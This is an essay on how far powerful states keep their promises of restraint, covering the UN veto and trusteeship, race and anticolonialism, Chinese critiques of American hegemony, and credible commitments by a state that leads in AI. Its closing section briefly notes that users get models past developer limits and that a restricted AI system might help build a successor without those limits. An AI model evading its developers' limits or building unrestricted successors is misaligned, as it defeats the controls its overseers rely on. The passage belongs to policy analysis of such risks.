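James (2023) shows in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto, although many people believe Stalin forced it on a reluctant United States. The leaders disagreed about whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. The Soviet Union refused to abstain because it expected to have no friends on the Security Council. The United States expected to have many, so abstaining would have been less risky for it. Even so, Roosevelt worried in January 1945 about a quarrel with Mexico in which the United States would have no vote.

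The State Department recommended a compromise in which a country could not block consideration of its own dispute, but the Council could act only if all the permanent members agreed. This would guarantee that nobody could use American forces without American consent. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin adopted a very similar rule at Yalta in February 1945. France later became the fifth permanent member.

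At the San Francisco conference that spring, smaller countries argued that the veto contradicted the equality of states. Australia proposed removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, who wrote his reservation to the International Court's jurisdiction a year later, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show delegates what would happen if they defeated the veto. The Charter also gives each permanent member a veto over amendments, so the other countries cannot remove the privilege without the permanent members' consent.

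The veto made the Charter's ban on attacking other countries a cheap restraint for the United States, as the war of 2003 confirmed.

### Smuts and the colonies

The best-known version of the imperial argument is the historian Mark Mazower's *No Enchanted Palace* (2009). Its central figure is Jan Smuts, South Africa's prime minister, who had helped to design the League and wrote the first draft of the Charter's preamble. The draft affirmed faith in fundamental human rights, but at home Smuts defended racial segregation, and his government denied nearly all Black South Africans a meaningful vote. Mazower argues that Smuts saw no contradiction because he regarded world organization as a way to preserve the British Empire and the leadership of white peoples, preferably with American help.

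Smuts's example is good evidence that people could use the language of human rights in 1945 without meaning racial equality. It is weaker evidence of why the UN took the form it did, since he did not design the veto or the Security Council. The Charter's provisions on colonies are better evidence of that.

The Charter created a trusteeship system, in which a country governed a territory under UN supervision and was supposed to prepare it for self-government or independence. James explains that it covered only former League mandates, territories taken from the defeated powers, and colonies that their rulers volunteered, though no ruler volunteered any. Under the Charter, governments with other colonies were to promote the inhabitants' well-being and report statistics to the UN on economic, social and educational conditions, but not political ones.

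The United States negotiated its own exception within the UN trusteeship system. Its military wanted to keep control of Pacific islands captured from Japan, and in 1947 they became a "strategic" trust territory under the authority of the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. After fallout from a test in March 1954 made islanders ill, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the explosions. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the tests continued.

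### Black Americans appeal to the UN

Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council is enforcing peace. The great powers had struggled over this before the San Francisco conference. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt*, from September 1944, lists domestic jurisdiction and human rights among the points on which they had not agreed.

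The historian Carol Anderson shows in *Eyes Off the Prize* (2003) that American delegates accepted human rights language in the Charter but wanted protection against its use at home. They knew that southern senators might reject a treaty that exposed segregation to foreign scrutiny. John Foster Dulles, then an adviser to the delegation, raised the treatment of Black people in the South as a difficulty.

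Black Americans soon tested the clause. In October 1947 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) gave the UN *An Appeal to the World*, a petition edited by W. E. B. Du Bois that documented discrimination in voting, schooling and the courts. Eleanor Roosevelt, who sat on the NAACP's board and represented the United States at the UN, refused to introduce it. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, but the proposal failed and made it easier for American officials to dismiss the petition as communist propaganda. In 1951 the Civil Rights Congress, a group close to the Communist Party, submitted another petition, *We Charge Genocide*, and the UN took no action on that either.

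Race was not the only obstacle, since the Commission on Human Rights had decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints from anyone. Anderson argues more generally that anti-communism pushed the NAACP to give up a broad campaign for human rights, including economic rights, and settle for a narrower one for civil rights. International embarrassment had some effect on the American government. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the case that ended legal school segregation, that discrimination was damaging the country's foreign relations. But the government acted out of concern for its reputation, and no UN body had required it to act.

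### Race and empire in liberal thought

Robert Vitalis traces some of the ideas behind these arrangements in *White World Order, Black Power Politics* (2015). He argues that early American scholars of international relations treated race relations as central to their subject. The field's first American journal began in 1910 as the *Journal of Race Development*. Vitalis also recovers the work of Black scholars at Howard University who challenged this thinking. One of them, Ralph Bunche, was a critic of empire who worked alongside its defenders to write the Charter's provisions on colonies, and he then ran the UN's trusteeship division.

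Jeanne Morefield's *Covenants without Swords* (2005) examines Gilbert Murray and Alfred Zimmern, two British liberals who promoted the League of Nations. She finds that they reconciled equality with empire by imagining the world as a family of nations in which some members were naturally in charge. In *Dreamworlds of Race* (2020), Duncan Bell studies writers around 1900 who believed that a union of Britain and the United States, founded on race, could bring peace. Elsewhere, Bell says that liberals disagreed about empire and that liberalism implied no single view of it.

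Something like the Anglo-American dream survived into the Second World War. Wertheim finds that in July 1941 planners at the Council on Foreign Relations, working for the State Department, proposed a permanent political tie with the British Commonwealth. They thought this partnership could use overwhelming force, but did not believe a universal organization could.

### India's complaint and the colonial declaration

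The General Assembly became more than a place to air grievances. In June 1946, more than a year before its independence, India complained to the UN about a South African law restricting where people of Indian descent could own and occupy land. Smuts replied that the law was a domestic matter. The United States and Britain wanted to ask the International Court of Justice first whether he was right.

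That December the Assembly voted 32 to 15, with 7 abstentions, that South Africa's treatment of Indians should conform to its international obligations, including those in the Charter. The United States and Britain voted against the resolution, which would have fallen short of the required two-thirds majority if one supporter had switched sides. In the same session the Assembly refused to let Smuts annex South West Africa, a former German colony that South Africa held under a League mandate. South Africa ignored the resolution about Indians, but India had established that the Assembly could discuss how a government treated a racial group inside its borders. Mazower devotes a chapter to Nehru and this dispute, so his book also describes how Smuts lost control of the institution he had helped to found.

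Newly independent countries then changed the balance of votes. The United Nations had four African founding members, including South Africa, and 26 African members by the end of 1960. On 14 December that year, the Assembly adopted a declaration calling for immediate steps to end colonial rule everywhere. The declaration rejected the main assumption behind trusteeship by stating that a lack of political, economic or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. It passed by 89 votes to 0, with nine countries abstaining, including Britain, France and the United States. Dwight Eisenhower had ordered the American abstention after a personal appeal from Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Zelma Watson George, a Black member of the American delegation, stood and applauded the result.

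Adom Getachew argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) that anticolonial leaders did more than extend a Western principle to new countries. The Charter mentions self-determination only twice, as a principle, and leaders such as Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah turned it into a right because they believed that, in a world of unequal states, their countries would still be dominated after independence. They also tried to build regional federations and, in 1974, to rewrite the rules of the world economy. Getachew presents both projects as failures, and she does not claim that UN votes ended the empires. India, Indonesia and Ghana were all independent before the 1960 declaration, and colonial wars and nationalist movements did far more than UN votes to persuade European governments to leave.

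Kathryn Sikkink's *Evidence for Hope* (2017) disputes the idea that human rights were a northern export. Latin American governments pressed for stronger human rights language at the San Francisco conference, and in spring 1948 they and the United States adopted a declaration of rights, months before the UN adopted its Universal Declaration. Steven Jensen's *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016) gives much of the credit for the breakthroughs of the 1960s to countries such as Jamaica, Ghana, Liberia and the Philippines. In 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against racial discrimination, the first UN human rights treaty with its own monitoring committee. Two years later the Commission on Human Rights gained authority to examine gross violations, with apartheid as the main example.

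Many of these governments were less enthusiastic when the violations were their own. The United States ratified the race convention only in 1994 and has never allowed individuals to bring complaints against it to the committee, so the successors of the 1947 petitioners still cannot do so.

### Origins and later use

Whether bad origins discredit the UN is a separate question from whether its weaker members later turned it against its founders. Smuts's motives do not make the preamble false, and India could appeal to the Charter's promise of human rights because he and others had put it there. Origins still matter when they survive in the rules, as they do in the veto. But the founders' racism does not show whether the United States limited itself, since a group of white governments could in principle have bound its strongest member tightly while treating everyone else badly.

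The Assembly's later use bears on self-binding because it shows whether the institution could make a founder do something it did not want to do. Even a clear case of this would support only part of Ikenberry's account, because self-binding has to be deliberate and Roosevelt's planners did not intend small states to use the Assembly against powerful ones.

The anticolonial majority put most of its pressure on Britain, France, Portugal and South Africa. As the United States lost its reliable majority, it used its veto more. It cast its first in March 1970 and has cast more than 80 since. In October 1974 it joined Britain and France in vetoing South Africa's expulsion.

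Rhodesia provides a harder test. The colony's white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, and the Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions that covered chrome, a metal used in stainless steel. The United States voted for the sanctions and kept them for several years, although American companies owned mines in Rhodesia and manufacturers had to buy more expensive Soviet ore. In 1971 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senator Harry Byrd Jr. of Virginia, that reopened the trade. Charles Diggs, a Black congressman from Michigan, and others sued to stop the imports. In 1972 a federal appeals court agreed that the United States was breaking its treaty obligations but held that Congress was free to break them.

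Congress restored the ban in March 1977, at the request of the new president, Jimmy Carter. By then Nigeria, a determined opponent of white rule in Rhodesia, had become one of the largest foreign suppliers of oil to the United States.

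## Chinese scholars on American hegemony and liberal rhetoric

The Chinese government now defends the United Nations, where it has a veto, but rejects American leadership. Several Chinese scholars have made the case against that leadership more carefully than the government has. Challenging the Communist Party is risky for them, and some advise officials. They still disagree with one another and occasionally with official policy, so their books are good evidence of the arguments Chinese policymakers hear, but weaker evidence of what those policymakers believe.

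### Yan Xuetong's moral realism

Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a realist who thinks most realists leave out leadership. He wants to explain why a rising state can displace a hegemon that still has the stronger economy, technology and armed forces. He argues that a state's strength determines its interests and its type of leadership determines how it pursues them.

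In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan Xuetong classifies leading states by whether others can trust them and whether they apply the same standards to everyone. He takes his main types from Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BC.

| | Consistent standards | Double standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | Humane authority | Hegemony |
| **Untrustworthy** | Tyranny | Fatuous leadership |

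A humane authority follows the moral rules it expects of others, and gives smaller states security and economic benefits. Its own good conduct entitles it to reward states that keep the rules and punish those that break them. A hegemon has strategic credibility, meaning its allies can rely on its promises, but it treats its rivals according to power. A tyranny is consistently untrustworthy.

Yan regards the United States after 1945 as a hegemon in this sense. American policy on nuclear weapons shows what he means by double standards. The United States has tolerated Israel's weapons and in 2008 agreed to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, while imposing severe sanctions on Iran and North Korea. An American official could reply that Iran and North Korea had signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and Israel and India had not, but few people think this difference explains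 the whole pattern.

Yan agrees with Western realists that rules depend on power, and would accept much of Mearsheimer's view that the strongest states write them. But Mearsheimer expects two equally strong states in the same position to behave in much the same way, whereas Yan thinks one might attract followers and the other drive them away, depending on who governs each.

Yan is surprisingly close to Ikenberry here, since both believe that a leading state gains support by limiting itself. They disagree about what keeps the state restrained. Ikenberry relies on institutions that are hard to leave, while Yan relies on leaders who see the value of a good reputation. Yan's account fits rather well with the American record of leaving and rejoining organizations under different presidents, but it is less reassuring to weaker states because the next leader may be worse.

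Yan's theory is hard to test unless he can identify a humane authority before seeing whether others follow it. Under the theory, a leading state also has a reason to behave morally only while it needs support. The United States has treated its European allies badly since 2025, which should help China if Yan is right. So far those allies have mostly spent more on their own defence, and none has asked China for protection.

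Yan has also publicly disagreed with his government. In a February 2016 interview, *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, he called for more military partnerships abroad and a more humane society at home. China has continued to avoid alliances and mutual defence pacts, according to the British policy institute Chatham House (2025).

### Relations, tianxia and symbiosis

Qin Yaqing, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, argues in *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2018) that a state's interests and identity depend on its relationships, so he objects to treating states as separate units with fixed interests. He grants that rules can restrain selfish states, but argues that they stop working when nobody can enforce them or when members no longer benefit. He would therefore add relational governance, a continuing process of negotiation and concession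 that builds trust. His examples include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members value regular consultation even when it produces few results.

Jervis similarly argued that institutions matter mostly before a crisis, by changing what states expect of one another. But Qin does not explain how to combine rules with relationships, and a small country may need the rules more. If the Philippines has a dispute with China, a process based on good relations gives it little to fall back on when relations are bad.

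Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a much larger change. His model is tianxia, or "all under heaven", the order that the Zhou dynasty set up after overthrowing the Shang around 1046 BC. The Zhou were a small people who suddenly had to govern a large territory with many vassals, and Zhao believes they succeeded by making membership more attractive than independence. A modern tianxia would have three features:

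- It would include the whole world, so that no country was an outsider.
- Its members would try to minimize the harm they do one another before maximizing their own gains.
- An improvement would count only if every member shared in it.

Zhao thinks liberalism cannot provide such an order, because it treats one civilization's values as universal and encourages everyone to pursue their own interests. He does not think the UN can provide it either, since the UN has little power of its own and rests on state sovereignty. This puts him at odds with Chinese officials, who call sovereign equality the first principle of international relations.

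William Callahan, a political scientist who studies China, argued in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that tianxia would be a new hegemony, an updated version of imperial China's hierarchy. Zhao can reply that leadership would be open to any people and would depend on solving common problems. But somebody has to decide what counts as a common benefit, and in a world without outsiders, a country that disagrees cannot opt out. American leaders have also claimed to act for everyone. Chinese theorists who admire the imperial past also tend to leave out its coercion, such as the Ming dynasty's invasion of Vietnam in 1406 and its twenty-year rule there.

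Ren Xiao and other scholars in Shanghai criticize a central claim of Ikenberry's account, that democracies are especially good at cooperating. They call this homogeneous symbiosis, the belief that states must resemble each other to live together, and argue that it leads powerful states to pressure those that are different. They would instead build order on difference, with each state contributing what it does best. The Cold War gives their argument some support. China and the Soviet Union were both communist but fought on their border in 1969, while the United States and China cooperated against Moscow for most of the following two decades.

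### Wang Jisi's bargain between two orders

Wang Jisi, of Peking University, is more interested in managing relations with the United States than in replacing its order. Leonard (2026) writes in *A New World Order?* that Wang described those relations as a "hot peace" about twenty years ago and now thinks it has become much hotter. Wang has advised the Chinese government to avoid escalation and to seek influence in countries that the United States neglects. Chu Shulong, of Tsinghua, warns Chinese strategists not to assume that American power will decline.

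In *The Plot Against China?*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Wang described an informal understanding that had kept the peace for decades. The United States would not openly try to destabilize the Chinese Communist Party's rule, and China would not deliberately weaken the American-led international order. He thought each side had come to doubt that the other was keeping to it.

This is the closest thing in Chinese scholarship to a bargain of mutual restraint between rivals. It had no treaty, court or voting rules, so if it worked, it was because each government could damage something the other valued. It also shows how much the two sides' ideas of restraint differ. Many Americans see support for human rights in China as harmless or as a duty, while Wang writes that Chinese leaders regard such interference as the most serious threat to their country's security.

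### Fu Ying's two orders

Fu Ying was China's ambassador in London before she chaired the foreign affairs committee of its legislature, so she speaks more as an official than as a scholar. In *Putting the Order(s) Shift in Perspective*, a speech at the 2016 Munich Security Conference, she suggested that the two sides are talking about different orders when Chinese leaders say they support the existing order and Americans accuse them of challenging it.

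She describes the American-led "world order" as resting on American or Western values, American military alliances, and international institutions including the UN. The "international order" that China supports consists of the UN, its institutions and international law. The two overlap in the UN, but China cannot support the American-led order "in its entirety" because Western governments reject its political system and the alliances ignore its security. That October, in China-US Focus, she more bluntly called the world order that the United States claims to lead a power structure.

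Fu's distinction resembles Mearsheimer's between a bounded Western order and a thin international one. It describes China's position reasonably well, since China has never belonged to the American alliances and is a permanent member of the Security Council. But that seat also lets China veto any authorization of force against itself, so much of its promise to uphold the international order requires little sacrifice.

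### The official version

The Chinese government's harshest statement is *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which the state news agency Xinhua issued on 20 February 2023 and the foreign ministry also published. It accuses the United States of political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony, and of using or discarding international law "as it sees fit". Much of its evidence is familiar, including the coup in Chile and American withdrawals from UNESCO and arms treaties.

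Some of Xinhua's account is poor. It lists the Arab uprisings of 2011 among the upheavals that the United States "orchestrated", although one of the first rulers to fall was Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, an American ally for three decades. The scholars are also more interesting on the causes of American conduct. Xinhua treats that conduct as bullying, whereas Yan tries to explain why even a hegemon keeps many of its promises.

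The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative*, which China's foreign ministry published in September 2025, is milder in tone. It sets out five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real results. The ministry writes that international law must apply to everyone "without any double standards", that developing countries should have more say, and that China wants to reform existing institutions without overturning them. It does not propose giving up China's veto, nor does it explain how to hold a great power to the rules.

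In June 2026 the government followed this with a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), which blames "a certain major power" for leaving international organizations and paralysing the WTO's dispute system. By the government's count, nearly 160 countries and international organizations support the initiative. Wang told Leonard that China deliberately proposes principles no country will oppose, rather than something specific such as condemning Russia, which makes the count less impressive. China says that every country's territorial integrity deserves respect, but it has never condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

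### Does China keep the rules it defends?

Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, argues that there are separate orders for military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information, so it makes little sense to ask whether China supports "the" liberal order. China supports some of these orders, opposes others and partly supports the rest. For example, it provides more UN peacekeepers than any other permanent member of the Security Council, but it has never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, which it signed in 1998.

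Johnston's approach makes both governments' rhetoric look too simple. American officials cannot infer from China's human rights record that it wants to destroy the trading system, and Chinese officials cannot cite their peacekeepers as proof that they respect international law in general. The approach also applies to the United States, which complied with many trade rulings but ignored the International Court of Justice over Nicaragua.

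The South China Sea is the hardest case for China's claims. In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. The convention makes arbitration compulsory but lets members exclude some subjects, and in 2006 China had excluded disputes about sea boundaries, historic title and military activities. China argued that the Philippine case was really about the excluded subjects, and refused to take part. The arbitrators decided in October 2015 that they could hear much of the case.

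On 6 July 2016 Fu gave another speech about order, *China and the Future of International Order* (2016), at Chatham House in London. She again said that China belonged to an order based on the UN and the principles of international law. She added that the Chinese people firmly believed they had owned the Spratly Islands since ancient times, and that the countries concerned should settle the disputes through negotiation.

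Six days later the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every point. They found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources across most of the sea, and held that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration. They did not decide who owned the islands, so China could have complied without giving up its claim to them, but it declared the award null and void.

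Like the United States in the Nicaragua case, China had accepted a system in which judges could rule on their own jurisdiction, but rejected the result when it lost. China's immediate loss was small because Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines two weeks before the award, set it aside in the hope of Chinese investment.

One breach is only modest evidence against China, as it was against the United States, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Expanded Ambitions, Shrinking Achievements*, a report by the European Council on Foreign Relations, finds that China resists any part of the order that infringes on its sovereignty, including arbitration. China has since promoted the International Organization for Mediation, a dispute body that opened in Hong Kong in October 2025. A mediator can suggest a settlement but cannot impose one, so China can avoid another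 award like the one in 2016.

A government can be right about another's double standards while having its own, so none of this refutes the Chinese criticism of the United States. But it does weaken the hope that Chinese leadership would be more principled. It is also a problem for Yan, because it suggests that a great power's strength and interests may explain its treatment of the rules better than its moral traditions do.

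### Why a promise has to persuade the rival

The Chinese critique would matter even if it were wrong, because a promise of restraint changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival believes it. Suppose that if China gave up some military precaution in return for an American promise, it would gain 1 if the United States kept the promise and lose 4 if it did not. China should accept only if it thinks the chance of the promise being kept is above 80%. An ally with good experience of the United States might put the chance at 90%. A Chinese official who agrees with Yan that hegemons reserve their reliability for allies might put it at 50%, and would refuse even if the promise were sincere.

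American restraint towards allies such as West Germany would do little to change that official's mind, because Yan would expect such restraint from both a hegemon and a humane authority.

The more firmly the United States binds itself to defend Japan or the Philippines, the safer those allies feel and the more China has to fear. Many of the Chinese scholars Leonard interviewed believe that the United States has moved to total competition with China and is using its allies to win. *The US Strategy to Maintain Hegemony and the Future of China-US Relations*, an article in *China International Studies*, describes the Biden administration's work with allies as part of a "hegemonic renewal" aimed at containing China. Ikenberry would see much of the same diplomacy as reassurance.

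China has the same difficulty when it makes promises. According to The Asan Forum, Xi Jinping told a conference of Asian governments and businesses in April 2021 that China would "never seek hegemony, expansion, or a sphere of influence", however strong it became. Two years later the Philippines, under a new president, gave American forces access to four more of its bases.

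## What the critiques imply for promises by a state that leads in AI

If the United States gained a large lead in artificial intelligence, other governments would want to know how it intended to use that lead. Ikenberry asked how a state that had suddenly become very powerful could reassure weaker ones, and a few researchers now ask the same question about AI. Patell and Guest, who work at the policy institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, give the most detailed answer in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). They draw on theories of bargaining and signalling by political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell rather than on Ikenberry, but the promise they examine is a form of self-binding. The United States would commit to refrain from "trampling", their term for using AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily.

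Like Ikenberry's, their argument does not rely on American generosity. A government that expects to be helpless later may decide to attack now, and a war with China or Russia would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

The extreme version of this fear is that AI will give one country a decisive strategic advantage, the lasting ability to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals. Such an advantage may not be possible. To have one over a nuclear power, the leader would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, even an early superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) might struggle to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed. But governments can go to war over dangers that do not exist, as the United States did in Iraq.

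Private companies are building the most advanced American AI, but rivals may see little difference between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

### Can a rival trust the promise?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states cannot trust promises by a state that leads in AI. In their example, Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. They propose that each power instead threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, starting with mild interference and escalating if the project continues. They hope this would eventually lead to agreed inspections.

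In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that threats to try would leave both sides dangerously ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He instead proposes mutual restraint, in which both governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises to work alone, so he would add better intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI and much stronger defences at home.

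The disagreement is partly about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI systems able to design their own successors could put one country far ahead within months or years. Mazarr expects many small steps, with much faster progress in some fields than in others, so that there is no single moment when one side gains complete dominance. If he is right, rivals will have many chances to see how the leader behaves as its power grows.

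*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) describes the competition as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers joint restraint to a dangerous race but will race if it expects the other to. A believable promise matters a great deal in such a dilemma, but much less if leaders think racing is best whatever the other side does. Donald Trump seemed to hold something like that view in November 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.

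### When the gains outgrow the penalty

Suppose the United States would lose 10 by breaking a promise, through reduced cooperation and trouble at home. If it would gain only 5 by breaking the promise today, it will keep its word. If it would gain 100 after acquiring a large AI lead, a loss of 10 will no longer deter it. In the terms used earlier, *g* has risen from 5 to 100 while *L* has stayed at 10.

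A government that would never abuse its power and one that is waiting for the chance to do so would both keep the promise today, so their good conduct now is very weak evidence of what either would do later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

The penalty for breaking a promise might also shrink. Other countries usually respond by refusing to cooperate in future, which matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

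But the leader might gain less from domination than it seems. A country with very powerful AI could become extremely rich and secure without attacking anyone, so the relevant gain is only what domination would add to that. Patell and Guest think this gives the leader some reason for restraint, though probably not enough to make its promise credible.

The United States also cannot solve the problem by making a large sacrifice in advance. Suppose each side would lose 20 from a preventive war. A restrained American government would sacrifice up to 20 to convince its rival not to attack. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 from domination later. It could therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained government was willing to make.

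A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better. In the example, a penalty of at least 100 would make even an aggressive government keep its word, so the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced. Ordinary reputational damage is unlikely to be that large.

### When leaders and aims change

A promise can also fail because the people behind it change. Game theorists call a state's hidden characteristics its "type", which here means how much its leaders would want to exploit a decisive advantage. In their standard models, a state's type is fixed. Patell and Guest point out that new leaders may want different things, and that the same leaders may want more once they can get it. They call this the type shift problem. American policy, such as that toward UNESCO, has changed with the president often enough for rivals to take the problem seriously.

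In their model, the rival chooses war if the chance of a shift towards aggression is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled. If those losses are 20 and 100, the rival will tolerate a risk of up to 20%. If each change of president carries a 10% chance of bringing in someone who would break the promise, the total risk is 19% after two changes and about 27% after three. The rival might therefore accept a promise that had to survive two new presidents, but not three.

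These numbers may understate the strength of promises, because they are based on the United States being certain to get a decisive advantage. A real rival would be unsure. It might see a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined risk would be 12%, which is too low to justify war. If a breakthrough raised each of the first two estimates to 90%, the risk would rise to about 40%. American promises would then have to lower the rival's third estimate from 50% to below about 25%.

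Modest reassurance from the leading state might be enough for a rival while a decisive advantage in AI still looks speculative. The reassurance also does not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make it harder for a new president to break the promise. For example, the Senate could confirm officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. Such laws would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack using AI might end sooner and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the weapons would soon exist.

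### Questions to ask of a promise

The disputes over the postwar order suggest five questions to ask of any promise by a leading state.

| Question | Warning from the postwar record | Encouraging answer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has the state kept it at a cost? | States kept many treaties that asked little of them | Its leaders gave up a use of AI that they wanted |
| Who can still penalize a breach after the lead? | Nobody could make the United States resume gold sales after 1971 | Others control something the leader would still need |
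| Does restraint depend on a rival's strength? | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when Russia was weak | The state kept its promise after a rival declined |
| Are outsiders covered? | American restraint was strongest towards close allies | Rivals and weak states can invoke the promise themselves |
| Does it remove a capability or only state an intention? | The UN Charter banned aggression but left the United States able to invade Iraq | Rivals can check that the capability is missing |

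The power shift problem makes it harder to judge a promise by what a state gives up to keep it, because a state that keeps a promise at some sacrifice today may still break it when the temptation is much greater. Evidence from a partial lead would help more. If the United States were the first country able to break into almost any computer network, and its leaders decided against an attack they wanted to make, rivals that found out would learn something about how it acts in conditions closer to those they fear. But the government would probably keep the decision secret.

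Patell and Guest suggest escrow as a penalty that would still work once the United States led in AI. A third party would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Money is a poor choice, since a sum that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. AI chips might work better. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them after a breach. If the United States turned aggressive, it might try to seize the chips, but it would have to strike its main target and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

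They also consider automatic penalties, citing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. Under that agreement, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But even an automatic penalty needs other states to carry it out, and when Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, Russia and China rejected the result.

Mazarr's position is closer to Hendrycks and Khoja's than it first appears, because both depend on a rival's strength. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Mazarr wants each country to remain able to retaliate after an attack, which he considers the true source of nuclear peace in the Cold War. Both approaches might prevent a war, but neither is self-binding, because the restraint comes largely from another state's power, which a large enough lead could remove.

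Many outsiders would be worse off than China. Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure adversaries that might otherwise start a preventive war. Brazil and Nigeria could not credibly threaten one, so the United States would not need to promise them anything for this reason. They also have no nuclear weapons, and an AI lead that was far from decisive against China might be overwhelming against them.

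The most convincing promise would remove the ability to break it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes trampling impossible or extremely difficult. Such a step would address both of their problems, because the state could not easily regain the option even if the temptation grew or a new president took office. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly did this. After leaving it, the United States took about two years to put the first new interceptors in their silos, which gave Russia some warning.

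For AI, the United States could build systems without the most threatening capabilities, or systems that refuse to use those capabilities even when the government asks. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Patell and Guest describe several serious difficulties:

- Users often find ways to make models do things that developers tried to prevent.
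- A rival would need to check the known systems and also be confident that there were no secret ones.
- A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people used to build them.
- A system with these limits might help to create a successor without them.

Nobody can yet provide a reliable guarantee of this kind, and a permanent one might be undesirable. People may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a dangerous mistake, and the methods that make a guarantee permanent could fix bad principles in place as firmly as good ones.

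### The commitments of 2026

The main AI commitments of 2026 are useful evidence of how governments and companies make promises when they are competing, though none was a promise not to trample other countries.

Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No outside body could hold Anthropic to the old pledge, so the company could rewrite it. Anthropic had the same chief executive before and after the change, which suggests that competition can alter a promise without a change of leadership.

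The new condition reverses the Cold War pattern, in which a strong rival encouraged restraint. A company that might pause only when it is well ahead is more likely to be cautious when its rivals are weak. This is mildly encouraging, since a state with a large lead could accept safety measures that it would reject in a close race. But keeping a promise not to exploit its lead might require the state to give up much more than the time it would lose by pausing.

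On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, check the controls with an internal team, hire an outside auditor and have their boards oversee the work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was then considering whether to give the accord legal force.

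The companies had hardly begun to carry out the accord by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. It is therefore too early to say whether they will comply when doing so is expensive.

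The accord also offers little to a foreign government worried about American power. Its controls are meant to stop models from doing things their developers did not intend, such as breaking into computer systems. They do not limit what the American government may do with a model that works as intended, and better control could make a model more useful for a deliberate attack. Still, the auditors might develop methods that governments could later use to check one another's promises.

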